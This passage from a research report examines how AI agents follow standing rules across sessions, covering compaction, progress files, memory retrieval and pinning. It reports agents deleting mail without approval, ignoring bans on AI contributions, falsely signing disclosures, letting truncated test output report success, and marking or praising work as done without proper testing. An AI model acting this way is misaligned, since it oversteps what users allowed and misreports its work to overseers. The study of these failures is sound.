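4 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 2.25

That corresponds to a compliance rate of 2.25/3.25, or about 69%.

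The average combines tasks with very different results. When agents built an analytics dashboard, the odds fell by about 17% per function, but when they built a login system, the odds did not decline steadily. Overall compliance was also much lower for reworking a sidebar (45.1%) than for the dashboard (71.3%), a bigger gap than any feature of the file produced. McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not set out to test for it, so it needs replication.

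If this result holds up, dilution can begin early. The sessions had a median of only 14 turns, and in those with a lapse, the first typically came at the fourth function. The result also complicates Gamage's finding that requirements outlast prohibitions, because the agent left out a required comment even though its earlier functions gave it examples to copy.

### Obedience in real projects

Voria and colleagues studied real work instead of set tasks. They matched 6,541 changes that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex had made in 268 projects to the version of the instruction file in force at the time of each change. For each rule whose effects were visible in the code, a language model wrote a small program to check whether a change complied. The researchers could test 2,053 rules this way.

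On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the changes it applied to. But they followed 54.4% of the rules every time and never followed another 37.3%, which left only 8.3% that they followed some of the time.

Some of this split comes from small samples. The median rule applied to only three changes, and 26.3% of the rules applied to just one, so their result had to be 0% or 100%. But small samples can't explain all of it, because 86.2% of the rules that applied to at least five changes were still at one extreme or the other.

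Faulty checks are a more serious problem. The researchers inspected 94 of the checking programs by hand and found that 27 tested for the wrong thing. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file as a literal requirement. A program with that mistake would tend to report a violation in every change, making it look as if agents never followed the rule. Other programs reported compliance when there was nothing relevant to check. The study also had no comparison without the rules, so agents might have done some of what counted as compliance anyway. The 59.8% is a rough estimate, and the 37.3% probably includes some rules that agents did follow.

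### Rules the agent never reads

A rule has no effect if it is in a file that neither the harness nor the agent opens. For example, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that Claude Code by default reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md. A developer who adds a private CLAUDE.local.md to a project that relies on AGENTS.md therefore switches off the team's rules in their own sessions, and gets no warning.

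More often, the rule is in a document that no harness loads. Many open-source projects have rules for AI-generated contributions, often in a contributor guide or a separate policy file. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents follow these rules. They used RepoComplianceBench, a set of 106 real problem reports from 49 open-source projects. In each run, an agent had to fix the problem and prepare a pull request, a proposed change for the project's maintainers to review.

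Agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), not counting cases where the harness loaded the rule automatically. In 242 of the 248 violations, the agent never opened the file. An agent's compliance rate in these runs therefore reflects its habits more than its willingness to follow the project's rules.

Listing the policy file in AGENTS.md may not be enough to get the agent to read it. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) quotes a developer guide's warning that Claude "will often ignore" a document if the instruction file gives only its path. The guide recommends explaining why and when to read the document.

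### Rules that require restraint

Yang and colleagues then tested whether agents comply when they do know the rule. They studied four kinds of rule: disclose the use of AI, run the required checks, refuse to contribute because the project bans AI contributions, and hand a particular step over to a human. Besides the unaided runs, there were three kinds of help:

- **Reminder:** AGENTS.md gained a sentence saying that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the project's AI policy.
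- **Quotation:** AGENTS.md gained the exact text of the rule.
- **Feedback:** after an unaided run that broke the rule, the agent received one message that named the rule and asked it to fix its submission.

The table shows how many of the valid runs were compliant. The feedback rows show how many runs the agent corrected, out of those that received feedback.

| Rule | Help | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
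|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose AI use | None | 7/30 | 5/30 | 12/30 | 11/30 |
| | Reminder | 4/29 | 9/29 | 18/30 | 11/30 |
| | Quotation | 6/30 | 18/30 | 23/30 | 23/30 |
| | Feedback | 17/23 | 11/25 | 18/19 | 18/19 |
| Run required checks | None | 14/26 | 1/25 | 23/25 | 11/26 |
| | Reminder | 12/25 | 2/25 | 21/25 | 12/26 |
| | Quotation | 12/26 | 2/26 | 23/25 | 11/26 |
| | Feedback | 13/14 | 27/27 | 2/2 | 16/19 |
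| Refuse to contribute | None | 0/29 | 0/29 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| | Reminder | 0/28 | 0/29 | 1/30 | 0/30 |
| | Quotation | 0/27 | 0/29 | 3/30 | 0/30 |
| | Feedback | 4/27 | 2/30 | 0/30 | 7/30 |
| Hand over to a human | None | 0/9 | 0/9 | 0/9 | 0/10 |
| | Feedback | 3/9 | 0/9 | 0/9 | 0/10 |

Quoting the disclosure rule helped three of the four agents. Quoting the rule about checks didn't help, as each agent ran them about as often as before. Feedback worked much better for both rules. It raised disclosure to between 55% and 97% of runs, depending on the agent, and the required checks to between 90% and 100%, including runs that had complied from the start. The results would probably be worse in practice, because the feedback here always identified the broken rule correctly.

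Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as "Claude", which is the main reason GPT-5.3-Codex improved so little. Yang and colleagues point out that the harness has the name of the model it is running and could fill it in automatically.

No agent refused unaided, and when the harness loaded a file quoting the ban, only GPT-5.5 refused, in 3 of 30 runs. Even when feedback named the ban and asked agents to withdraw their contributions, they mostly kept them. A count of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 11.6%, and 0 out of 9 with up to 33.6%, so the results for handing over are especially uncertain.

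Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work but resist those that undo it. This conclusion fits the feedback results, where complying meant discarding a finished contribution. It doesn't explain the quotation results, because the agent could read the ban before it started work.

A conflict with the task explains those better, since the user had asked for a fix and the project's rule forbade one. But conflict can't be the full explanation, because users in Chen's experiments also asked for things that a rule forbade, and agents that could see the rule never broke it. Chen's agents had to decline only a single action, such as sending one email, whereas refusing to contribute meant abandoning the whole job. The rules in Chen's experiments were also a company's rules for its own agent, while a ban on AI contributions comes from maintainers who are strangers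 to the user.

The scoring was also strict. The agents only prepared pull requests in a sandbox, and a person could still have decided not to submit them. Yang and colleagues would have counted a violation even if an agent had written the fix, told the user about the ban and left that decision to them.

They also argue that more capable models resist more, because after feedback GPT-5.5 withdrew in none of 30 runs and GPT-5.3-Codex withdrew in 2 of 30. A difference of two runs is far too small to show that, and GPT-5.5 was also the only model that refused before receiving feedback. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may behave differently. For now, a project that is serious about such a ban needs to enforce it outside the agent, for example with a check that blocks the contribution.

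### Rules that are out of date

Instruction files go out of date when the code changes and nobody updates them. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company projects, which found that developers never changed 73.8% of these files after first saving them. They also cite a check of 356 public projects, which found that 23.0% had instruction files that appeared to refer to code that no longer exists.

Xu and Wu tested what agents do with an outdated file by building 40 small Python projects in which the file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, a file might call for print when the code used logging. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project, and each feature involved four or five such choices.

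The agents followed the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%). Claude Code usually did so knowingly, since it pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, while Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80 replies. Codex also changed working code in 20 runs so that it followed the file, and in 17 of those runs the code no longer passed the tests that came with the project.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text on a web page can't take control of an agent. As a result, models also rank an outdated instruction above the code.

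The proposed remedy is a sentence in the user's instruction file telling the agent to follow the existing code when the code and the documentation disagree, and to report every disagreement. With this sentence, agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices, never rewrote existing code, and passed the tests in every run.

That is an improvement only if the file is the outdated source, as it was in all 40 projects. Suppose the shop's developers have just adopted logging and added their style rule because the old code is full of print statements. An agent given Xu and Wu's sentence would probably keep using print. The half of the sentence that tells the agent to report conflicts is safer, because it lets a person decide which source is right. Both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs that included it.

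The 90.1% is also far higher than most of the compliance rates measured by McMillan and by Yang and colleagues. One likely reason is that these rules settled choices the agent had to make anyway. It had to write a status message in some form, and following the file took no extra step.

An outdated command causes less visible trouble. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three real outdated lines in 732 runs, using two models and 22 bug-fixing tasks. One line, much like the first rule in the shop's file, gave a command for running tests in a folder that the developers had since moved. Agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs. The command found no tests, but the agents often shortened its output in a way that made the system report success. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs with this line, the agent's first check of its fix ran no tests.

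The agents usually noticed the wrong command within a few steps and still fixed the bug in nearly every run, so a success score would not reveal the problem. Sonnet made about two more tool calls per run than with a correct command, an increase of a third. Deleting the line did not reduce Sonnet's calls, because it then had to work out how to run the tests by itself. Correcting the line eliminated the extra calls, but no agent did that, so each new session would start with the same mistake.

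## Progress files and task lists: records the agent writes for itself

An instruction file gives every session the same rules but doesn't record what earlier sessions did. An agent that works on a project for days needs that record too, because each new session starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project staffed by engineers in shifts, who each arrive knowing nothing about the previous shift. Progress files and task lists serve as handover notes, which the agent writes to disk for the next session to read.

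Anthropic found that compaction alone wasn't enough for such projects. When engineers ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop with only a short request, such as building a clone of the chat site claude.ai, it failed in two ways. The agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what the half-finished code was for. Later in a project, it would see that several features already worked and declare the job done.

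### Anthropic's two-part harness

The first session sets up the project for the later ones. It writes a list of features, a progress file called claude-progress.txt, and a script that starts the application. It then makes a first commit, a saved version of the code in the version-control system git. For the claude.ai clone, the list had over 200 features, all initially marked as failing. An entry for the invented online shop would look like this in the same format:

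```
{
  "category": "functional",
  "description": "A customer can remove an item from the basket",
  "steps": [
    "Add two items to the basket",
    "Remove one of them",
    "Check that the total has fallen by its price"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Later sessions use the same model, tools and system prompt as the first, and only the opening message differs. It asks the agent to work roughly as follows:

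1. Check which folder it is in, then read the progress file and the git history.
2. Read the feature list and choose the most important feature that doesn't pass yet.
3. Start the application and check that the basics work, fixing anything that is broken.
4. Build the chosen feature, and only that one.
5. Test it in a browser, clicking and typing as a user would.
6. Change "passes" to true, commit the code, and add a summary to the progress file.

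The agent may change only the "passes" field in the feature list. The prompt includes a strict rule against removing or editing tests because doing so could lead to missing or faulty features. A later session can use the list to identify remaining work only if it still covers everything the user asked for. An agent that deleted a difficult feature, or reworded it to match what it had built, could mark every listed feature as passing before the application was finished.

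Anthropic chose JSON, the format shown above, because the model was less likely to overwrite or inappropriately change a JSON file than one in Markdown, a format for ordinary text. The post gives no figures for this. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), a talk by two Anthropic staff, adds that the format doesn't prevent destructive edits. The restriction is a rule in the context, and the agent can break it. A small program could enforce it by comparing the file before and after each session and rejecting any change the rule doesn't allow.

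The harness seems well suited to preventing agents from stopping early, since an agent that finds 80 failing features on the list has a clear reason to continue. But although Anthropic observed agents stopping early, it doesn't report how often this happened with or without the list.

### How much handover notes help

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured the value of such notes. They gave an agent running on the open-weight model Qwen 75 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports, and interrupted it at fixed points, such as after its first edit to the code. This produced 181 unfinished sessions. A second agent then took over each session with the same code and the original task description. It received either no other record, the first agent's full log, a free-form summary, or a structured note with fixed fields.

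The table shows the median number of events (actions by the agent and results from its tools) that the second agent needed, and the share of tasks solved.

| Record supplied | Qwen takes over | Gemma takes over | Devstral takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 99 events, 46.4% solved | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
| Full log | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
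| Free-form summary | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
| Structured note | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

The notes mainly saved effort. They cut the number of events by 20% to 46%, but significantly raised the share of solved tasks only for Devstral, which was the weakest of the three models when working without notes. In 61 of the 181 handovers, the code was already correct, so the second agent only had to avoid breaking it.

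The full log did better than either kind of note, though it made the opening prompt about nine times as long. A log of several days' work wouldn't fit in a context window, so long projects need some kind of summary. These tasks were fairly short and each had only one handover, so the experiment can't show whether the savings continue over dozens of sessions.

### Separating the builder from the judge

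In Anthropic's first harness, the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. Claude tended to mark features as complete without testing them properly. Anthropic reports that browser tools improved this dramatically, but the agent still couldn't see some things, such as the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that relied on those alerts tended to have more bugs.

Anthropic's follow-up post, *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026), reports that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The new harness therefore divides the work among three agents. A planner expands a short request into a product specification, a generator builds the product, and an evaluator uses the running application and grades it.

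The agents communicate through files. Before each stage of the build, called a sprint, the generator writes down what it will build and how to check it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal until they agree on a contract. The contract for a game's level editor had 27 criteria, including that dragging with a tool should fill a rectangle with tiles. The evaluator tried the tool and found that it placed tiles only at the two ends of the drag. If any of the evaluator's grades falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets the evaluator's findings.

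Rajasekaran compared this harness with a single agent by giving both the same request, for a program that makes retro video games. Both used Opus 4.5. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. Its program looked plausible, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the keyboard. The full harness took 6 hours and cost $200. Its game was playable but still had faults, such as a wall too high to jump over.

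Each ran once, and Rajasekaran judged the results. The harness run also cost 22 times as much and used a much more ambitious specification, with 16 features. The comparison shows that the whole arrangement can produce a better program, but not how much of the improvement came from the separate evaluator.

A separate evaluator can still be too lenient. Early versions found real bugs, then decided they were minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran repeatedly read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong, and rewrote its prompt. In Rajasekaran's experience, making a separate evaluator sceptical is much easier than making a generator critical of its own work, but the post doesn't report how often either arrangement wrongly approved features.

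Anthropic removed parts of the harness as its models improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush to finish work as it neared its context limit, so the earlier harness gave it a fresh context for each session. Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so Rajasekaran went back to one continuous session with compaction. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also removed the sprints and had the evaluator check the whole application after each long round of building.

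That version built a music production program in 3 hours and 50 minutes for $124.70. Planning cost $0.46, three rounds of building cost $113.85, and three rounds of evaluation cost $10.39. The evaluator found that the record button didn't record anything and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. Evaluation was only 8% of the total cost, but the two rounds of building that followed the evaluator's criticism cost $42.77.

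Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Claude Code was saving relevant memories automatically, and that Anthropic had cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for the newest models with "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". But coding scores are a poor guide to whether agents still follow their rules, as Salle and colleagues found when they studied compaction.

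### A ten-day run on written records

The agent that Nijkamp and colleagues ran for ten days depended on its files even more heavily. A timer started the main agent at intervals, for 211 working periods in all. Each time, the agent re-read files covering the current state of the work, the human supervisor's earlier decisions, the plan, the open questions and the details of current experiments. A hook prevented each period from ending until the agent had updated the state file, whereas Anthropic's first harness only asks for such an update in the prompt.

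Nobody changed the model's weights during the run, so later sessions could benefit from earlier ones only through the files and the harness. In one case, three helper sessions had left a training job running at 958 seconds per step, with no explanation of why it was slow. The main agent listed six possible approaches, most promising first, with a prediction for each. It then wrote a new directive every half hour, and a helper re-read it before every action. The helper recorded its plan and the measured result of each trial. Within one session, the time per step fell to 180 seconds.

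Some of that improvement probably came from the main agent's continuing advice rather than from the record itself. The main agent then put the successful settings into the written briefs of cheaper helper sessions. This is better evidence for written records, because the helpers could use the settings without the stronger model that had found them.

The researchers did not run the project without the files for comparison, and they call it "an existence proof rather than a benchmark". It shows that an agent can carry what it has learned across dozens of resets by writing it down. Writing something down may not be enough to make later sessions obey it, though, since some helpers stopped too early despite their briefs.

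### When the record is wrong

A new session has no memory of earlier work to check a note against. Suppose an agent working on the online shop writes "the payment tests are broken, ignore them" when the tests have actually found a bug. Every later session may then ignore the failures and leave the bug in place. Prabaker and Wilson describe a similar problem with the first harness, where the opening session could list hundreds of features and commit later sessions to its design mistakes. For this reason, Rajasekaran told the planner to leave out technical details.

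*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studied how such errors persist. An agent draws a mistaken lesson from one task, stores it, and acts on it in the next. The record of that next task contains the mistaken action, so the agent may draw the same lesson from it again, even if the original note has been deleted.

One study tested four kinds of memory on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, using three models. Averaged over the nine combinations of task type and model, agents succeeded in 53.5% of new tasks when they stored raw records of past attempts, 49.0% when they stored only the lessons, and 49.3% when they stored both. Agents did best, at 59.9%, when they kept the raw records, drew fresh lessons from them for each task when that seemed useful, and then discarded the lessons.

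These results measure success, so they don't directly show how much of the difference came from repeated errors. The researchers did find that flawed lessons were associated with similar flaws in later ones, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. The lessons also came from many separate tasks, whereas a progress file follows a single project. Still, the results suggest that a progress file should record what happened, such as which command failed and with what message, so that the agent can reconsider what it means in later sessions.

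Some harnesses already encourage this. KC and Budathoki told the second agent to treat the notes as evidence and check them against the code. Nijkamp and colleagues required every number in a state file to come with the name of its source file. Neither study tested what happens without these precautions.

Agents can also fail to use a correct record. In one set of tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memories supplied to the agent included the right value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

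### When the record leaves out the constraints

A progress file can be accurate and still omit the user's rules. For Yue's inbox, it might have read "Reviewed everything up to March and found 140 messages to delete. Next: April." That would show a new session where to continue, but not that it had to wait for her approval.

These formats make it easy to leave out constraints. Anthropic's feature list has fields for what the application should do and how to check it, but none for how the agent may work. The online shop's list could describe 200 features without mentioning that the agent must never edit the billing scripts. The fields KC and Budathoki list for their structured notes include changed files, test results, uncertainty and the risk of undoing a change, but not constraints. This mattered less in their experiment because the second agent always received the original task description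 too.

In Anthropic's setup, later sessions start with a different message from the first. A rule that appeared only in the user's original request would reach them only if the first session wrote it down, or if the developer put it in an instruction file or the later prompt. For example, the sample progress file in Anthropic's documentation lists two completed pieces of work and the next step, followed by a reminder not to remove tests.

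None of these sources measured how often progress files omit constraints. The closest evidence is from Salle and colleagues' coding sessions, where compaction summaries dropped instructions about how to work far more often than instructions about features to build. A progress file is also a summary that a model writes to continue a task, so it probably has a similar bias unless its format specifically requires constraints.

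In Nijkamp and colleagues' format, each helper's brief had a section for constraints beside its goal, and the main agent re-read the supervisor's decisions whenever it started. Some decisions were reserved for the supervisor, and the run's records show nine of these. The researchers say the files kept the agent within its instructions, but they don't report a violation rate.

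## Retrieving constraints and putting them back in front of the model

A rule stored on disk affects an agent's next action only if the harness puts it back into the model's context. A larger context window doesn't remove this problem, because a large window can still start each session empty. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes context length, which is how much text a model can take in at once, from long-term memory, which is whether information from one step or session is still available later.

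If there are only a few rules, the harness can insert all of them every time. But an assistant that has worked with someone for months may have thousands of stored notes, and then the harness has to select which ones to insert.

### How an external memory works

An external memory is a store outside the model from which the harness selects items to add to the model's input. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, built a deliberately simple one called BRIDGE. It did about as well as much more elaborate systems on two standard memory tests, and better than the best of them on a third. It works in four steps:

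1. Write: when a session ends, or after about 2,000 tokens, a model writes a note on what the user wanted, what changed and how the user phrased it.
2. Store: the harness saves the note, the original text and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning.
3. Select: when a new request arrives, the harness searches for the stored items that best match it and keeps the top ten.
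4. Insert: the harness adds these ten to the model's input in date order, three as original text and seven as notes.

The select step combines two searches. The first compares the embedding of the request, q, with the embedding of each note, n:

similarity = (q · n) / (‖q‖ ‖n‖)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction, which usually means that the texts are about the same thing. The second search looks for shared words. Each search ranks the notes, and BRIDGE adds up the ranks like this:

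score = 1/(60 + rank by meaning) + 1/(60 + rank by words)

A note that ranks first by meaning and fourth by words scores 1/61 + 1/64 ≈ 0.032. A note that ranks twentieth on both measures scores 2/80 = 0.025. A note ranks high on either measure by resembling the request.

### When a rule doesn't resemble the request

This works well for facts, because a question about which database the online shop uses resembles the note that answers it. But the system has to retrieve a prohibition when the agent is about to break it, and the request at that moment may not resemble the prohibition at all. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the scripted user wrote "Keep going" just before agents began deleting mail. Nothing in that message would have led a search to return a rule about waiting for approval.

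*Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) gives another example. A user once told the agent to write "USD" next to amounts of money, and now asks about a company called Beta Inc. The rule applies to the answer, but its embedding isn't similar to the embedding of the company's name.

One study tested whether agents apply past corrections to new work, using 71 scenarios in which a user corrects an agent's work on one company and later asks for similar work on another. When the harness searched the logs of past sessions and inserted the closest matches into the model's context, agents complied with 55% of what the corrections required. With two memory systems designed mainly for facts, compliance was 12% to 15%. With the best system developed in the study, it was 95%.

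That system matches rules by situation rather than by wording. A model first rewrites each correction as a command, then finds the point in the old session at which knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. The harness stores the rule with the situation at that point as its trigger. Between tool calls in later sessions, it compares the agent's situation with the stored triggers and inserts any rule whose trigger matches. Formatting rules have no particular trigger, so it inserts them at the start of the session.

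The 95% score doesn't show how much the triggers contributed. An earlier version without them scored 82%, but the final version also rewrote users' corrections as commands. Agents using the earlier version often ignored corrections in the user's original words but reliably followed rules the system wrote as commands, so the rewriting probably accounts for some of the gain. Another limitation is that Vahdat and Vaezipoor designed both the system and the test.

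A system can also match rules on explicit fields. *RIMRULE* (2026) reports that ordinary embeddings don't capture the fine distinctions between rules well, so its system converts both the rules and the current situation into a fixed vocabulary before comparing them. A system could then tie a rule about deleting mail to the delete tool, regardless of the user's last message.

An agent may not follow a rule even after the rule has been retrieved. Liu and colleagues planted rules as passing remarks in a history of ten sessions, then gave the agent an ordinary task. In one scenario, the user mentions that every public endpoint (an address where outside programs can reach the service) must limit how many requests it accepts. After seven more sessions on other subjects, the user asks for a new password-reset endpoint without mentioning the limit. BRIDGE retrieved the rule in all 20 scenarios the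 researchers checked, but the model tended not to act on it. Another system, LangMem, which stores facts one by one, did better.

Perfect retrieval was easy here because the search returned ten items from a history of ten sessions. The more useful result is that presenting the retrieved rule more prominently closed most of the gap with LangMem, without any change to what BRIDGE stored or found. A model can easily overlook a passing remark in one of ten notes. Showing all ten items as original text, instead of only three, also raised compliance by 13 percentage points.

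*MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents use stored memories, likewise reports that many failures come after retrieval, when the agent has the constraint but doesn't act on it correctly. *PM-Bench* (2026) tests prospective memory, the psychological term for remembering to do something at the right moment later. Its results also suggest that agents have trouble partly with noticing the moment, and not only with remembering the intention.

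### Pinning

Pinning avoids the selection problem by reinserting every rule. Chen proposed it as a remedy for the violations that compaction caused in the nine-rule experiment. In outline, the harness does the following:

```
pinned = []            # kept apart from the conversation

when someone gives a standing rule:
    add its exact words to pinned

when the conversation gets too long:
    replace the older messages with a summary
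    insert every rule in pinned, word for word

at each step:
    check that every rule in pinned is in the context
    if one is missing, insert it again
```

In Yue's case, the harness would have stored "don't action until I tell you to" when she typed it and put those words back in front of the model before its next action. Leaving the instruction out of the summary would then have done no harm.

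Pinning reduced the violation rate after compaction from 30% to 0% across all seven models. The rate stayed at 0% in a larger repeat with five of the models, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%. Pinning also worked with all four compaction methods that Chen compared, including the one that cuts old messages without summarising them. The pinned text was about 47 tokens long, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token conversation.

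A rule can also make an agent refuse things it should do. Chen tested for this with permitted versions of the same actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company or buying something under the spending limit. Agents with a pinned rule completed 99% of these, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the earlier conversation. Chen suggests that stating the rule clearly helps the model tell permitted actions from forbidden ones.

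Asking the summariser to keep the constraints is simpler but much less effective, because it can fail to follow that instruction too. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to preserve every constraint that should govern later replies. This raised the share of constraints that survived summarisation in their chat records from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss, and from 3.3% to 37.6% with a Qwen model.

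Pinning can't protect an expectation that the user never stated, because the harness can only pin a rule that someone has put into quotable words. Models also can't always detect when text in the conversation falsely invokes the operator's authority to cancel a pinned rule.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) independently developed a similar design in *Ghost in the Context*. The design, which Chen calls SafeContext and the paper's current version calls ControlCapsule, keeps rules from competing with ordinary text for space in the context. The paper reports no measured advantage over the simpler method of inserting the exact rules that currently apply and checking each action before it runs. It also notes that with either method, the model may still misjudge whether a rule's condition has been met or which customer the rule covers. For example, an agent with "Delete the old records once the backup has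 succeeded" word for word in its context can still be wrong about whether the backup succeeded.

### Finding the rules to pin

Users rarely label their rules, so a harness that pins them must first recognise them in ordinary messages. Wang and colleagues built an extractor for this from a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, without extra training.

After each user message, the extractor receives that message, the assistant's previous reply and the list of rules found so far. The previous reply is included only to explain phrases like "do that going forward", and the list prevents duplicates. The extractor adds an instruction from the message to the list only if it would clearly still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. Each entry contains a one-sentence version of the rule and the words that support it. After compaction, the harness appends the whole list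 to the summary.

"Make this email shorter" would fail the test, since it concerns a single email. "Show me every email before you send it" would pass.

The table shows how many planted rules survived and how often a model then chose an action that followed the rule over one that broke it. A model choosing at random would follow the rule 50% of the time.

| Records | Rules kept by summary | Rules kept by extractor | Compliance with summary only | Compliance with extractor's list |
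|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Web research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Compliance was within about two percentage points of what the researchers achieved by appending the correct rule themselves. The extractor took at most 13 seconds to process a chat record, and the records averaged 257 user messages.

The extractor did worst on rules about actions, such as not sending email on the user's behalf, keeping 88.2% of them. It kept 97.1% of preferences, such as using metric units. Losing an action rule is likely to do more damage than losing a preference, so the average somewhat overstates how well the extractor works.

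The design also has gaps that these tests don't measure. The extractor looks for rules only in the user's messages, so it would miss a company policy in a document the agent had opened. It also has no step for removing a rule that the user has withdrawn. A harness could show users the list and let them correct mistakes and remove outdated rules.

### Why restating the rule didn't stop every deletion

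Pinning reduced violations to zero in Chen's tests, but agents in the inbox experiment still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions after the user restated the rule. Yet the same model, gpt-oss-120b, complied in 99.7% of the cases that a judge could score in another of Wang and colleagues' tests when the rule came right after the summary. In that test, the model could write its own replies and tool calls.

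The most likely reason is the number of opportunities to fail. Chen's agents and those in the free-reply test each faced a single request with the rule freshly inserted. An agent in the inbox could keep working until it had filled another 100,000 tokens, and a single deletion anywhere in that time counted as a violation. Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of following a visible rule at each step, and that the steps are independent. Over 140 steps, the chance of at least one violation would be:

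1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

Real steps aren't independent, so this only illustrates how a very reliable agent could fail in 13% of long sessions.

Two other features of the experiment probably contributed. The user restated the rule only once, so more and more text separated it from the agent's later actions. The agents also continued from the same summaries as before, and at least one summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent that resumed from such a summary had both a description of deletion as its job and an instruction to wait.

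The formula for the violation rate shows how much a better memory could achieve here. If an extractor raised r, the share of sessions that kept the rule, from 0.25 to 0.95 and nothing else changed, the rate would be:

0.05 × 0.373 + 0.95 × 0.08 ≈ 0.019 + 0.076 = 0.095

That would cut the violation rate from 30% to 9.5%, but about four-fifths of the remaining violations would come from sessions in which the rule was present. Even with perfect memory, the violation rate would still be 8%, the rate in those sessions (v_kept).

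That floor is uncertain. The same calculation gives about 14% if we instead use the 13% from the sessions with the restated rule. The floor also depends on the task. In Chen's experiment, v_kept was 0 and v_lost was 38%, so an r of 0.95 would leave a violation rate of about 2%. Better storage and retrieval can prevent nearly all violations in short tasks like Chen's, but not in the inbox task.

### Repeating the rules on every turn

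If a rule loses influence as text accumulates, the harness could insert it before every action, not just after compaction. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AdaPlanBench* on 307 household tasks. In each task, a model proposes a plan, such as a way to get wrinkles out of a suit, without knowing all the constraints. A simulated user reveals a constraint only when a plan breaks it, for example that there is no iron at home or that the user worries about very hot tools. The model then revises the plan.

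Models often broke constraints they had already learned about, an average of 0.8 times per task across ten models. The researchers stopped the run in 17.9% of tasks because the model had gone two turns without running into a new constraint or finding a valid plan.

They then gave four models a tracker that appended every constraint revealed so far to the model's input on each turn. The share of tasks that ended with a plan satisfying all constraints rose by roughly 5% to 15%. Accuracy rose by less than 3% for three of the four models.

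The two measures differ because an accurate plan also has to work. Judges scored each plan on whether the tools were available and physically capable of what the plan required, and on whether the plan was safe and would achieve the goal. A plan can avoid the iron and everything hot but still fail to remove the wrinkles. The tracker helped models respect the constraints, but they still had to find a good solution among the remaining options.

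In another test, models received feedback on why a plan was poor. Accuracy rose by about 10%, but the share of valid plans fell by about 20% for two proprietary models and 40% for two open ones. The models apparently broke constraints they had previously satisfied while addressing the latest complaint. A harness that sends an agent criticism should therefore probably repeat the standing rules with it.

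### A second model that decides when to remind

Repeating everything on every turn takes up space and may distract the agent. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a more selective approach at Meta. A second model, called the memory agent, watches the working agent and sends it a reminder only when one seems useful.

At each step, the memory agent reads the task description, the last eight messages and its own store of notes. The store contains a private progress report, lasting facts such as requirements and file locations, and a record of what the working agent has tried. The memory agent first updates the store, then either writes a short reminder for the working agent's next step or sends nothing.

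In one airline task, a customer claimed Gold status and asked for compensation, although the records showed an ordinary membership. The working agent paid the compensation when it ran alone, but when it ran with the memory agent, it received a reminder to rely on the verified records. In another case, a reminder stopped the working agent from changing a basic-economy ticket, which the airline's rules forbid.

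The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which involves command-line work, and τ²-Bench, which involves customer service under a company's rules.

| Tasks | Working agent | Solved without memory agent | Solved with memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (85 tasks) | Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| | Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| τ²-Bench (278 tasks) | Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
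| | Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

The gains were larger for Sonnet, which received help from a stronger model. Opus improved by two tasks out of 85 on Terminal-Bench, which could easily be chance.

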